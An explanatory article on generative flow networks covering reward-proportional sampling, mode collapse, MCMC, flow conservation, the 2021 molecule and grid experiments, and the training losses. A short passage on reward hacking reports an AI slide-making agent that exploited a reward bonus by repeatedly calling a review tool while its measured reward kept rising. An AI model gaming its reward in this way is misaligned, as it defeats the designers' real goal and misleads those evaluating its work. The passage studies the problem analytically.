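# Sampling in Proportion to Reward: Generative Flow Networks and Related Methods

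## What it means to sample in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a machine-learning model that builds objects such as molecules, schedules or sentences one step at a time. Researchers train it to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score, so an object that scores twice as high should appear twice as often. Most other methods that learn from a score look for the object with the highest one. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with drug discovery in mind. Later work applied it to DNA sequences, computing schedules and causal graphs, and *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) lists much of this work.

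People who use GFlowNets hope for varied output, and some also hope that a sampler will rely less on errors in its score. Researchers disagree about how new the method is, because reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error) has closely related methods. The "flow" in the name is probability moving through a network of partly built objects. GFlowNets are distinct from normalizing flows and from the "flow matching" used in image generators.

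### Policies, objects and rewards

A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds a piece at each step, such as an atom or a word. Its *policy* assigns probabilities to the possible next steps, given what has been built so far. A full sequence of steps is a *trajectory*, and it ends in a *terminal object* x. Only the terminal object receives a *reward* R(x), which is a positive number.

Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, illustrates the idea with a Galton board, in which beads fall through rows of pins, bounce left or right at each one, and land in bins. Each path represents a trajectory, and each bin represents a terminal object. On a board with four rows of pins and five bins, six paths end in the middle bin and one ends in each outermost bin, so with fair bounces the middle bin collects six times as many beads as an outermost one. Training a GFlowNet amounts to adjusting the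 odds at every pin until the bins fill in the desired proportions, regardless of how many paths lead to each.

Those desired proportions are the *target distribution*. In the basic case the target probability of x is R(x)/Z, where Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects.

Suppose there are only four molecules, A, B, C and D, with rewards 8, 7, 4 and 1, so the total reward Z is 20. A policy that maximizes reward makes A every time. A proportional sampler makes A in 40% of draws, B in 35%, C in 20% and D in 5%. This gives more variety but lowers the average reward from 8 to 6.5.

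Suppose a step-by-step policy is to produce these percentages, and its first step is a choice between a ring and a chain. The ring can become A or D, and the chain can become B or C. The rewards of A and D add up to 9 and those of B and C to 11, so the policy should start with the ring 9 times in 20. It should then turn the ring into A 8 times in 9, which gives A a probability of 8/20, or 40%. The policy therefore reaches A, the best molecule, through the less likely first step. When only one route leads to each partial object, as here, the right weight for a partial object is the total reward of all the finished objects it can become. *One Proposal for Every Margin* (2026) uses this fact.

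### Two meanings of "proportional to reward"

Sampling in direct proportion to reward often favors high-reward objects too weakly. If 1,000 different molecules that each score 1 replaced molecule D, Z would rise to 1,019, and A, B and C together would make up less than 2% of the draws. Mediocre objects usually outnumber good ones by far more than that, so practitioners sharpen the target distribution with a number called the *inverse temperature*, β.

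One way is to raise the reward to a power β and sample in proportion to R(x)^β. With β = 4, the weights of A, B and C become 4,096, 2,401 and 256, while each of the thousand poor molecules stays at 1. The three good molecules then make up 87% of the draws.

The other way is to sample in proportion to exp(βr(x)), where r is the reward on its original scale. Writers describe both as sampling in proportion to reward, or nearly so, yet the odds come out very differently. For the original four molecules:

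| Molecule | Reward | Maximizer | R | R² | exp(r) | exp(2r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100% | 40% | 49% | 72% | 88% |
| B | 7 | 0% | 35% | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| C | 4 | 0% | 20% | 12% | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| D | 1 | 0% | 5% | 0.8% | 0.07% | under 0.001% |

The odds between two objects depend on the ratio of their rewards under the power form and on the difference under the exponential form, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing which form it belongs to. Changing units so that the same molecules score 80, 70, 40 and 10 leaves the power form's percentages unchanged, but under the exponential form with β = 1 it raises the odds of A over B to about 22,000 to 1. Adding 10 to every original reward leaves the exponential form's percentages unchanged but flattens those of plain proportionality to 30%, 28%, 23% and 18%.

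This matters in practice because reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness leads to the exponential form, where β is one divided by the weight on the bonus. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as an example of a low weight. At that weight, an answer that scores 0.99 is about 22,000 times less likely than one that scores 1, other things being equal.

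Converting between the two forms is easy, because exp(βr) is R^β with R defined as exp(r). GFlowNet researchers do this routinely. For example, *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025) sets the reward to exp(−E/T), where E is a cost and T a temperature. How strongly a GFlowNet favours the best objects therefore depends on how its reward is defined. The formulas also don't show whether the probabilities apply to trajectories or to finished objects, a difference Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A game designer who wants a character to move in many styles may care about varied trajectories, while a chemist cares about the molecule and not the order in which its atoms were added.

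### Entropy, divergence and mode collapse

The *entropy* of a policy π, H(π) = −Σ π(x) log π(x), measures how spread out the policy is. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 for the maximizer to 1.39 for a policy that makes all four molecules equally often. The proportional sampler has an entropy of 1.21, so it is as varied as choosing uniformly among 3.3 molecules. The exp(r) sampler has an entropy of 0.65, equivalent to 1.9 molecules.

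Entropy does not depend on how similar the objects are. Suppose A and B differ by a single atom and C comes from another chemical family. A policy that samples A and B equally often has an entropy of 0.69, slightly higher than the exp(r) sampler's, but never produces C. Researchers call a separate region of high-reward objects a *mode*. *Mode collapse* occurs when a policy's output concentrates on a few modes even though other good ones exist.

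The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a policy is from its target, and it has two directions. The *reverse KL*, KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/p(x)), averages over what the policy π produces. The *forward KL*, KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/π(x)), averages over the target p. If a policy always makes A and the target is the proportional one, the reverse KL is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, but the forward KL is infinite because the target includes three molecules that the policy never makes.

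This is why reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering". *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) blames reverse KL for the loss of variety when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. It also explains that developers use reverse KL anyway because it needs only samples from the policy, which are easy to get, whereas forward KL needs samples from the target, which they don't have. GX-Chen and colleagues think the labels are misleading here, because the target itself may already put almost all its probability on one mode. Their objection is reasonable, since both divergences reach zero only when policy and target are identical, so a flexible enough policy, fully trained, will match the target with either one. The choice of divergence matters for policies that fall short of their target, which may be most policies in practice.

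Some of the disagreement about collapse comes from how the word is defined. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats a policy as safe from collapse if every option has a nonzero probability, and proves that a KL penalty for straying from a suitable starting model guarantees this. An exp(10r) sampler also passes that test, though it would make molecule B only about once in 22,000 draws. Measuring how concentrated the probability is seems more useful, since an alternative has no benefit if it never appears in the samples.

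### Losing alternatives and trusting a bad score

Besides losing good options through mode collapse, a policy can go wrong by learning from a *flawed reward*, which rates some objects higher than the designer's real goal would. The policy may then come to favour those objects. This is commonly called reward hacking, though papers define the term differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) requires only that some badly overrated choice exists. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also require that optimization moves the output towards high-scoring objects while results on the real objective get worse. Their definition is better for comparing policies because it depends on what a policy does with the flaw.

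The four molecules show how much the two problems differ. Suppose the score is wrong about just one molecule, whose true value is only 1.

- If the error is in B, the maximizer never meets it. It goes on making A, with a true worth of 8. The proportional sampler makes B 35% of the time and averages 4.4.
- If the error is in A, the maximizer gets 1 every time, and the sampler averages 3.7.

The sampler's entropy is 1.21 in both cases. It depends only on the probabilities, which come from the scores, so it carries no information about which scores are wrong. (Four molecules probably flatter the maximizer. Among millions of candidates, the very highest score is more likely to be a mistake.)

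Collapse can also happen with a perfectly accurate reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on a grid with four equally good regions and a reward known exactly. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in wide use for language models, put most of its probability on one of the four, even with a bonus for randomness. Their explanation is that the push an outcome receives in training is its advantage over the average multiplied by its current probability. Of two equally good outcomes, the one that happens to be more frequent gets the bigger push, and its lead grows. (Some worse outcome has to remain in play. If everything earned the same, no outcome would have an advantage and nothing would move.)

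Biological sequence design can have the opposite problem, where the sampler is varied but the score is unreliable. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (Kim, Kim et al., 2024) compared a learned score with laboratory measurements for every DNA sequence of eight letters. The score was accurate on its training data but much less reliable further away, in the regions a GFlowNet also samples. On a task with a fluorescent protein of 238 amino acids, a standard GFlowNet method produced sequences that were more diverse and more novel, but of lower quality, than those from a rival that only edits a natural protein. When Kim and colleagues kept their sampler closer to known sequences, quality rose and diversity fell slightly.

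The two failures sometimes occur together, which may be why people confuse them. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an AI agent learned to make slides with a set of software tools. The reward included a small bonus each time the agent used one of these tools to review the deck. The agent ended up calling that tool and little else, while its measured reward kept improving. Here a flaw in the reward caused the collapse. Wang and colleagues classify mode collapse in image generators as a form of reward hacking. That seems too broad, because Sinha and colleagues observed collapse when the reward had no flaw to exploit. Fixing one problem therefore does not necessarily fix the other.

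### Why exact sampling is hard

Four rewards are easy to add up, but real problems have too many objects. Li and colleagues give the example of a tour through 20 cities, which has about 10^18 possible orders. Without the sum Z, we can't compute the target probability of any single tour. A policy that builds a tour step by step must also choose the next city with the right probabilities at each partial tour, and these depend on the total reward of all the ways to finish it.

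*Markov chain Monte Carlo*, or MCMC, is the classic way around the missing sum. It starts from some object and keeps making small random changes, in such a way that the time spent at each object eventually matches the target. In the best-known version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, each round goes as follows:

1. Propose a random change to the current object, such as swapping one fragment of a molecule.
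2. Compare the rewards. If changes in both directions are equally likely to come up, accept any change that raises the reward, and accept one that lowers it with probability equal to the new reward divided by the old.
3. If the change fails this test, stay put and count the current object again.

The chain accepts a proposed move from A (reward 8) to C (reward 4) half the time and always accepts a proposed move from C to A. These acceptance probabilities don't depend on Z, because it cancels in the ratio of the two target probabilities.

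A chain that makes only local changes moves slowly between modes separated by a wide stretch of poor objects, as Deleu explains. If the only path from A to B led through a molecule with reward 0.008, the chain would accept that first step once in a thousand attempts. Users also discard the early part of a run, when the chain still depends on its starting point, and successive samples tend to be similar.

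A GFlowNet is an *amortized* sampler, meaning that it does the searching during training and afterwards builds each new object in a single pass. Separate passes give independent samples, so there is no need to wait for a Markov chain to mix. The difficulty is now in training, which *GFlowNet Foundations* notes would be just as intractable as MCMC if the modes had no structure to learn from. For example, a network that has seen several modes can guess where another might be if good molecules share fragments, but not if they are scattered at random.

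A Markov chain gets closer to its target distribution the longer it runs, whereas a poorly trained policy keeps making the same errors however many samples it draws. Training a policy seems most useful when someone needs many samples from one target, such as a laboratory that can test thousands of candidates in a batch.

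## The case for learning the whole distribution

Drug discovery is a case of this kind, and Bengio and colleagues based their 2021 argument for GFlowNets on it. Nobody can try every candidate molecule on patients, so researchers use a series of tests that get more accurate and more expensive. A docking simulation estimates how well a molecule binds to a target protein, and promising molecules go on to tests on cells, then mice, and eventually clinical trials. Each test approximates the next. Machine-learning researchers add an even cheaper approximation at the start, a *proxy* model that learns from past results to predict a new molecule's score. The generator uses this prediction as its reward, and the laboratory tests a batch of the generated molecules.

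### Why a batch should be varied

The proxy is sometimes wrong, so the laboratory can't rely on testing only the top-scoring molecule. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the batch to be a representative set of high-scoring molecules from around all the modes.

Suppose the proxy gives high scores to three chemical families, whose real chances of working are 60%, 50% and 30%. If all the molecules in a family work or fail together, a batch from the best family alone has a 60% chance of containing a working molecule, however large it is. If the families also work or fail independently of each other, a batch with a few molecules from each has an 86% chance. The gain comes entirely from scoring errors shared across similar molecules. If each molecule worked or failed independently, a large batch from the best family would do at least as well. Proxies probably do make shared errors, because a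 model that scores one molecule wrongly tends to score similar ones wrongly too.

Variety also helps in later rounds. The laboratory's results go into the proxy's training data, and the generator then learns from the updated proxy. If a batch covers only one family, the proxy improves only on that family, and the generator gets no new information about the others.

Chemists already had other ways to get varied batches. Some of these compare candidates with one another, so the computation grows at least with the square of the batch size. Bengio and colleagues had in mind batches of a hundred thousand, which synthetic biology might make possible. A batch that size contains about 5 billion pairs. A GFlowNet draws each candidate separately, so doubling the batch only doubles the computation. The drawback is that it does not compare a new molecule with the rest of the batch, so if one family holds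 nine tenths of the total reward, that family will supply about nine tenths of the molecules.

These arguments support variety in general, but they don't show that sampling in exact proportion to reward is best for a laboratory. In the three-family example, a few molecules from each family would be enough. Proportionality does, however, give training a precise target.

Drug researchers still give much the same reasons for wanting variety. Renz, Luukkonen and Klambauer (2024), in *Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design*, add that a varied search can find compounds that others have not patented. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, applies the argument for variety to proteins for which nobody knows in advance what kind of molecule will work.

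### When several paths lead to one object

Step-by-step policies with this aim existed before GFlowNets. In *Approximate Inference in Discrete Distributions with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Buesing, Heess and Weber (2019) built each object by filling in a list of variables one at a time, in a fixed order. Each partial list can then be reached in only one way, so the possible lists form a tree. Their method, TreeSample, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from game-playing programs. TreeSample passes the logarithm of the total weight below each branch back up the tree, instead of the usual best or average score, so the value at the root is log Z. The policy then weighs branches as in the earlier ring-and-chain example, and it samples exactly from the target once the search has covered the whole tree.

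Molecules have no such order. A program can often build the same molecule by attaching its fragments in many different orders, so paths that branch can merge again. The partial molecules form a *directed acyclic graph*, a network of one-way steps without loops. Writing molecules as text doesn't remove the problem, because one molecule can have several valid strings in SMILES, the usual notation.

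Bengio and colleagues worked out what happens if a policy ignores this. Let n(x) be the number of paths that lead to x. Suppose the policy weighs each partial object by adding up the rewards at the end of every path out of it. It then treats the network as a tree in which x appears as n(x) separate leaves, each with reward R(x). As a result, x comes up with probability

n(x)R(x) / Σ n(x′)R(x′)

instead of R(x)/Z.

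In a toy example, a builder adds two letters, each an A or a B, and ignores their order, so AB and BA are the same object. The rewards are 4 for AA, 2 for AB and 2 for BB. The paths that start with A end in rewards of 4 and 2, a total of 6, and the paths that start with B end in 2 and 2, a total of 4. The path-counting policy therefore starts with A 60% of the time. From A it goes on to AA four times in six, so it produces AA 40% of the time. It also produces AB 40% of the time, 20% through A and 20% through B.

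| Object | Reward | Paths | Path counting | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 4 | 1 | 40% | 50% |
| AB | 2 | 2 | 40% | 25% |
| BB | 2 | 1 | 20% | 25% |

AB ends up as common as AA, although its reward is half as large. The bias grows quickly with size. With ten letters, 252 orders lead to the object with five As and five Bs but only one leads to ten As, so if their rewards are equal, path counting makes the mixture 252 times as likely. Larger molecules become exponentially more likely because more paths lead to them. Bengio and colleagues raise the same objection to soft Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. As they describe it, soft Q-learning makes the probability of a *trajectory* proportional to the reward, so an object with many trajectories gets too much probability.

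One remedy is to allow only one order for building each object. If the builder cannot add an A after a B, the totals become 6 for A and 2 for B, and the path-counting policy gives the correct 50%, 25% and 25%. The fixed order that Buesing and colleagues use has the same effect. A fixed order is less convenient for molecules, which have no natural first atom.

### Conserving flow

Bengio and colleagues keep all the paths and change what the weights mean. Imagine water that enters at the empty object, runs along the construction steps and drains out at the finished objects. Write F(s→s′) for the flow along the step from s to s′, and F(s) for the total flow through s. An amount R(x) must drain out at each finished object x, and at every unfinished object after the start, as much must flow out as flows in. In one equation, for every s′ other than the start,

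Σ F(s→s′) = R(s′) + Σ F(s′→s″)

The sum on the left runs over the parents of s′ (the objects one step before it), and the sum on the right runs over the children of s′. R is zero for unfinished objects. The policy moves from s to s′ with probability F(s→s′)/F(s).

In the two-letter example, 2 units must arrive at AB, and they can come from A or from B. Split them equally. A then passes 4 units to AA and 1 to AB, so F(A) = 5, while B passes 1 unit to AB and 2 to BB, so F(B) = 3. The flow at the start is 8, which is Z. This gives the following policy:

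- At the start, choose A with probability 5/8 and B with probability 3/8.
- From A, go to AA with probability 4/5 and to AB with probability 1/5.
- From B, go to AB with probability 1/3 and to BB with probability 2/3.

AA then has probability 5/8 × 4/5 = 1/2, and BB has probability 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4. AB can be reached through A or B, so its probability is 5/8 × 1/5 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. All three probabilities are correct.

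This works in general because the policy visits each object s, finished or not, with probability F(s)/F(s₀), where s₀ is the start. The proof is a short induction.

1. Every trajectory begins at s₀, so the policy visits it with probability 1, which equals F(s₀)/F(s₀).
2. Take any other object s′ and suppose the claim holds for all its parents. (There are no loops, so we can always deal with the parents first.) The policy reaches s′ by visiting some parent s and then stepping to s′. The probability is therefore the sum over the parents of F(s)/F(s₀) × F(s→s′)/F(s). F(s) cancels, and what remains is the total flow into s′ divided by F(s₀), which is F(s′)/F(s₀).
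3. For a finished object F(x) = R(x), so its probability is R(x)/F(s₀). The policy always finishes somewhere, so these probabilities add up to 1. F(s₀) must therefore equal the sum of all the rewards, Z, and the policy makes x with probability R(x)/Z.

The equal split at AB was a free choice. If u units of AB's flow come from A, then F(A) = 4 + u and F(B) = 4 − u, and any u between 0 and 2 gives the same final percentages. At u = 2 nothing flows from B to AB, as with the builder that never adds an A after a B. *GFlowNet Foundations* explains that the rewards alone don't determine how flow divides among the paths. A *backward policy* sets the division by giving the probability of each preceding object given the present one. Designers can split the flow equally, prefer shorter paths, or let a network learn a split that makes training easier.

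The flow through a partial object also no longer equals the total reward of everything it can become. With the equal split, F(A) is 5, although the rewards of AA and AB add up to 6, because half of AB's reward flows through B.

### Turning the equation into a loss

Real problems have far too many objects to solve these equations directly, so a neural network estimates the flows, and training reduces the mismatch between inflow and outflow. Comparing the raw flows would work badly because flows near the start are enormous and flows near the end are tiny. Overestimating a flow of 1,000,000 by 1% gives a squared error of 100 million, while an estimate of 2 for a flow of 1 gives a squared error of only 1.

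Bengio and colleagues therefore compare logarithms. Their *flow-matching loss* for a trajectory τ is

L(τ) = Σ ( log[ε + Σ F(s→s′)] − log[ε + R(s′) + Σ F(s′→s″)] )²

where the outer sum runs over every object s′ on the trajectory after the start, and the inner sums run over its parents and children as before. On this scale (ignoring ε) the 1% error contributes about 0.0001 and the doubled flow 0.48. The small constant ε reduces the weight of negligible flows, and Bengio and colleagues set it close to the smallest possible reward.

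With the path-counting numbers from the two-letter example, AB receives 2 units of flow from A and 2 from B, but its reward is only 2. Flows match everywhere else, so the whole loss comes from AB, where it is (log 4 − log 2)², or 0.48. Computing this requires both of AB's parents, including the one the trajectory didn't pass through. Soft Q-learning uses only the parent on the trajectory, so it doesn't correct for the extra path.

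Training resembles temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects its estimate for one state using its own estimates for later states. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can make optimization difficult. In their molecule experiments, they multiplied the loss at finished objects by ten so that the network would learn the values there accurately and could then use them to learn the values of earlier states. Networks learn faster with a later loss called trajectory balance, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*.

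The training trajectories don't have to come from the policy itself. They can come from a more exploratory policy or from old data, which makes the method *off-policy*. Bengio and colleagues prove that it still gives an exact sampler, with probabilities R(x)/Z, under three assumptions:

- The training trajectories have *full support*, meaning that every path the correct policy could take has some chance of appearing among them.
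- The network has enough capacity to represent a set of flows that satisfies the conservation equation.
- Training finds a global minimum of the expected loss.

The loss is never negative, and it is zero when the flows are consistent. Since the network can represent consistent flows, a global minimum must have zero loss on every path that training covers. With full support, training covers all the relevant paths, and the induction proof then shows that the network samples in proportion to reward.

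These assumptions are hard to satisfy. With 10^16 possible objects, no training run visits more than a tiny fraction of them, so the result depends heavily on how well the network generalizes. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the loss is small but not zero. *GFlowNet Foundations* gives an example of a failure caused by poor coverage. If every object in the training data has a reward of 1, the network may sample trajectories uniformly, even though most of the objects it has not seen should have almost no probability.

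Bengio and colleagues trained a network on fixed data from a 30-by-30 grid. It matched the target distribution much better when the training trajectories ended at points spread evenly over the grid than when a random policy had produced them.

### The grid experiments

For their main test, Bengio and colleagues used a four-dimensional grid with eight positions along each side, or 4,096 cells. The builder starts in one corner, and at each step it either raises one coordinate by one or stops. The reward is about 2.5 at sixteen peaks (one near each corner), about 0.5 in the areas around them, and a small amount R₀ everywhere else. The experiments used R₀ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Lower values make it harder to cross from one peak to another.

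A method that weights each outcome by the number of paths leading to it would fail badly on such a grid. In a two-dimensional version, 924 paths lead to the peak at (6, 6), but only 2 lead to the equally good peak at (1, 1). Based on 30,000 samples, the GFlowNet matched the target distribution almost perfectly on this two-dimensional grid.

Bengio and colleagues compared the GFlowNet in four dimensions with Metropolis–Hastings and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They ran each method ten times per setting, measuring how far its sampling frequencies were from R(x)/Z and counting the peaks it visited.

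The GFlowNet found all sixteen peaks, and lowering R₀ slowed it only slightly. Metropolis–Hastings needed exponentially more samples to reach the same accuracy. It also took much longer to visit every peak as R₀ fell, because a chain rarely accepts a step into the low-reward region between peaks.

PPO found all the peaks in a reasonable time only with a large entropy bonus. The bonus had a weight λ of 0.5, whereas values far below 1 are usual. With this setting, PPO was faster than uniform sampling but much slower than the GFlowNet. Soft Actor-Critic, another reinforcement-learning algorithm with an entropy bonus, found at most 10 of the 16 peaks at any setting tested. The results clearly favour the GFlowNet, but the problem was tiny, and the GFlowNet's inventors implemented and tuned the competing methods themselves.

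### The molecule experiments

The molecule task was much larger. The builder assembled up to eight fragments from a library of 72, which allowed up to 10^16 different states and between 100 and 2,000 possible actions at a time. The reward came from a proxy that had learned from 300,000 docking scores for soluble epoxide hydrolase, a protein that plays a role in respiratory and heart disease. Most scores fell between 0 and 10. Bengio and colleagues compared the GFlowNet with PPO and with MARS, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method designed for molecules. After a million molecules each, averaged over three runs, the results were as follows:

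| Method | Mean reward, top 10 | Mean reward, top 1,000 | Mean similarity, top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 8.45 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| PPO | 8.25 | 7.82 | 0.62 |
| MARS | 8.31 | 7.64 | 0.59 |

Similarity compares the chemical features of two molecules on a scale from 0 to 1. Molecules from a random policy have a similarity of 0.23 and very poor rewards. The GFlowNet's best molecules were only slightly better than its competitors', but it found many more good ones, and they were more varied. In its best run it found 2,339 molecules with a score above 8, compared with 233 in the proxy's training data. It also found more than 1,500 distinct scaffolds, the cores of rings and the links between them, above that score, while MARS found fewer than 100.

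The comparison with PPO is weaker than it looks. PPO's entropy weight in this experiment was 0.000001, which is practically no bonus, although PPO had needed 0.5 on the grid. PPO was also trained on R(x)^4 and the GFlowNet on R(x)^10, though Bengio and colleagues report that a higher exponent didn't help PPO. The experiment therefore shows that a nearly pure maximizer settles on similar molecules, but not how well a properly tuned entropy bonus would have worked.

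The GFlowNet did not reach its target either. In a log-log plot of its predicted flow into each molecule against R(x)^10, the points should lie on a line with a slope of 1, but the fitted slope was 0.58. A molecule with twice the reward of another should be 1,024 times as likely, but at that slope its predicted flow is only about 56 times as large. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the network was rarely trained on molecules with high rewards. The sampler still found many good and varied molecules, so finding them is not evidence that a sampler follows its target closely.

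They also tried rewarding logP, which measures how much more readily a substance dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. Because a sampler that covers all the modes of a reward also covers the useless ones, the GFlowNet soon found molecules with logP values above 20, which they call biologically uninteresting (ibuprofen's is between 3.5 and 4).

The most relevant experiments are those that simulated repeated rounds of testing, since the original argument concerned them. Bengio and colleagues started with docking scores for 2,000 molecules. In each round they generated 200 more, docked them and retrained the proxy. After 1,800 docking runs, the GFlowNet's ten best molecules averaged 8.83, compared with 8.27 for MARS. The GFlowNet's molecules were also more varied, with a mean similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.64 for MARS. They report no numbers for PPO because its training was unstable.

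In a similar test on the grid, the initial data covered 4 of the 16 peaks. The GFlowNet reached 10 peaks within five rounds, and the Markov chain reached 10 within ten rounds. PPO had reached 8 by the end.

These results fit the argument, but they don't isolate variety as the cause, because the GFlowNet also found higher rewards with only one round. The final evaluation used a docking simulation, and a molecule that scores well in one still has to pass several more tests before it can become a drug.

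### Later checks on the molecule results

Counting errors can still occur even with the right equations. Ma, Bengio and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* that different actions sometimes produce the same object in a single step. For example, a ring of six identical carbon atoms has six equivalent places to attach the next fragment. If the program treats these as six different results, it gets the probabilities wrong.

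Kim, Lee and Oh (2025) measured the effect in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* by training a GFlowNet to build connected graphs with six nodes, each with a reward of 1. There are 112 such graphs, so Z should be 112, but the network learned a value of 26,706. That is almost exactly the number of graphs when the nodes are labelled and each labelling is counted separately. The network had learned to sample labelled graphs evenly, which favours graphs with few symmetries. Multiplying each reward by the graph's number of symmetries (the ways of swapping nodes that leave it unchanged) corrects the sampling, though Z is still off by a constant factor.

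When a program builds with ready-made fragments, as in the 2021 molecule task, the bias favours symmetric fragments instead. Kim and colleagues drew 5,000 molecules on that task from an uncorrected GFlowNet and found 5,220 copies of cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms. Applying a correction that also accounts for the fragments' symmetries reduced this to 1,042. Yet the average reward of the top molecules rose only from 0.941 to 0.952, and diversity hardly changed. The usual measures can therefore miss a large error in the distribution. Kim and colleagues think earlier results remain valid if readers keep the problem in mind.

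An independent comparison was less favourable to GFlowNets. Renz and colleagues tested twelve molecule generators on three protein targets, limiting each to either 10,000 calls to the scoring function or ten minutes of computing time. They counted *diverse hits*, high-scoring molecules that differ from one another by more than a set distance. GFlowNet and MARS both did poorly, despite good results in earlier studies. The best generators were networks that output molecules as SMILES strings.

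A budget of 10,000 calls is a hundredth of what the GFlowNet had in 2021, so the result may mostly reflect how slowly it learns. *Augmented Memory*, a 2024 paper on one of the SMILES methods, likewise describes GFlowNets as diverse by construction but less efficient with samples. Several of the methods that beat the GFlowNet were ordinary optimizers. Renz and colleagues had made them produce varied molecules by setting the reward to zero for any molecule too similar to a hit the generator had already found.

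## How the samplers are trained

Computing the flow-matching loss requires every parent and child of each object on a trajectory, which is slow when a molecule has hundreds of possible next steps. Later losses still enforce conservation of flow but express it through two policies. The *forward policy* P_F(s′|s) is the probability of stepping from s to s′. The *backward policy* P_B(s|s′) is the probability that s came just before s′.

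### Detailed balance

We can work out the flow along one step from either end. It is the flow through s times the forward probability, and it is also the flow through s′ times the backward probability. *Detailed balance* sets the two equal:

F(s) P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) P_B(s|s′)

In the earlier two-letter example, the rewards are 4 for AA, 2 for AB and 2 for BB, and AB's flow is split equally between its parents. A has a flow of 5 and sends 1/5 of it to AB, so the step from A to AB carries 5 × 1/5 = 1 unit. Calculating backward from AB gives the same amount, because AB has a flow of 2 and half of it comes from A, which is 2 × 1/2 = 1 unit.

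If this holds at every step, flow is conserved. Adding up the left side over all the parents of s′ gives the total inflow, and the right side adds up to F(s′) because the backward probabilities sum to 1. The loss for one step is

L(s→s′) = ( log [ F(s) P_F(s′|s) / (F(s′) P_B(s|s′)) ] )²

with R(x) in place of F(x) at a finished object. The network has to learn the flow through every unfinished object as well as the forward policy, and it may learn the backward policy too.

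This loss spreads information about rewards slowly because each comparison involves only two neighbouring objects. Suppose a molecule built in eight steps has a high reward. The first update raises the estimated flow only through the partial molecule one step earlier, and training must visit that partial molecule again before the estimate rises for the one before it. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this slow *credit assignment*. In practice, the problem is less severe with a neural network than with a table of separate numbers, because one change to the network's weights alters its estimates for many objects at once.

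### Trajectory balance

Malkin, Jain and colleagues, in *Trajectory balance*, removed the intermediate flows. If we multiply the detailed-balance equations for all the steps of a trajectory, each intermediate flow appears once on both sides and cancels. What remains is

Z P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ|x)

where P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the trajectory τ, and P_B(τ|x) is the product of the backward ones. The loss is again the squared logarithm of the ratio:

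L(τ) = ( log [ Z P_F(τ) / (R(x) P_B(τ|x)) ] )²

Besides the policies, the network now learns only one number, Z. If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the sampler is exact. This follows from summing both sides over all the trajectories that end at x. The left side becomes Z times the probability of making x, and the right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of those trajectories sum to 1.

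The table shows the loss for the path from the start to A and then to AB before training, after one made-up update, and at the exact solution. The backward policy is uniform, and the untrained network treats every choice as equally likely and guesses that Z is 12.

| | First guess | After one update | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| P_F(A from the start) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.625 |
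| P_F(AB from A) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Z × forward probability | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Reward × backward probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | 1.21 | 0.35 | 0 |

The reward affected the first step immediately, without repeated visits. But the update lowered both probabilities on the path, even though the first was already too low, because the loss is a single number for the whole path and doesn't separate the error at each step. Updates from other paths have to correct this. On the path to AA, for example, Z times the forward probability is initially 3 and the reward is 4, so the update raises the probability of A. Averaged over all four paths, the first update also raises the probability of A, as it should, but the average over a small sample of paths can easily lower it. Trajectory balance therefore assigns credit quickly but has noisy gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the network).

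On the docking task from 2021, Malkin and colleagues measured the correlation between a molecule's log reward and the log of its probability under the trained sampler. In the best runs it was 0.31 for flow matching, 0.80 for detailed balance and 0.86 for trajectory balance. Trajectory balance also ran up to five times as fast as flow matching, because it doesn't have to list an object's parents. A perfect sampler would have a correlation of 1 and a slope of 1, but a sampler with a slope of 0.58, the value fitted in 2021, could also have a correlation of 1. The correlations therefore show that molecules with higher rewards tended to get higher probabilities, but they don't establish that the probabilities were proportional to reward.

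Long trajectories can also dominate training, because their errors sum more terms and so tend to be larger. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) counters this by dividing each squared loss by the length of its trajectory.

### Subtrajectory balance

The same cancellation works for any stretch of a trajectory. For a segment σ that runs from s to s′,

F(s) P_F(σ) = F(s′) P_B(σ|s′)

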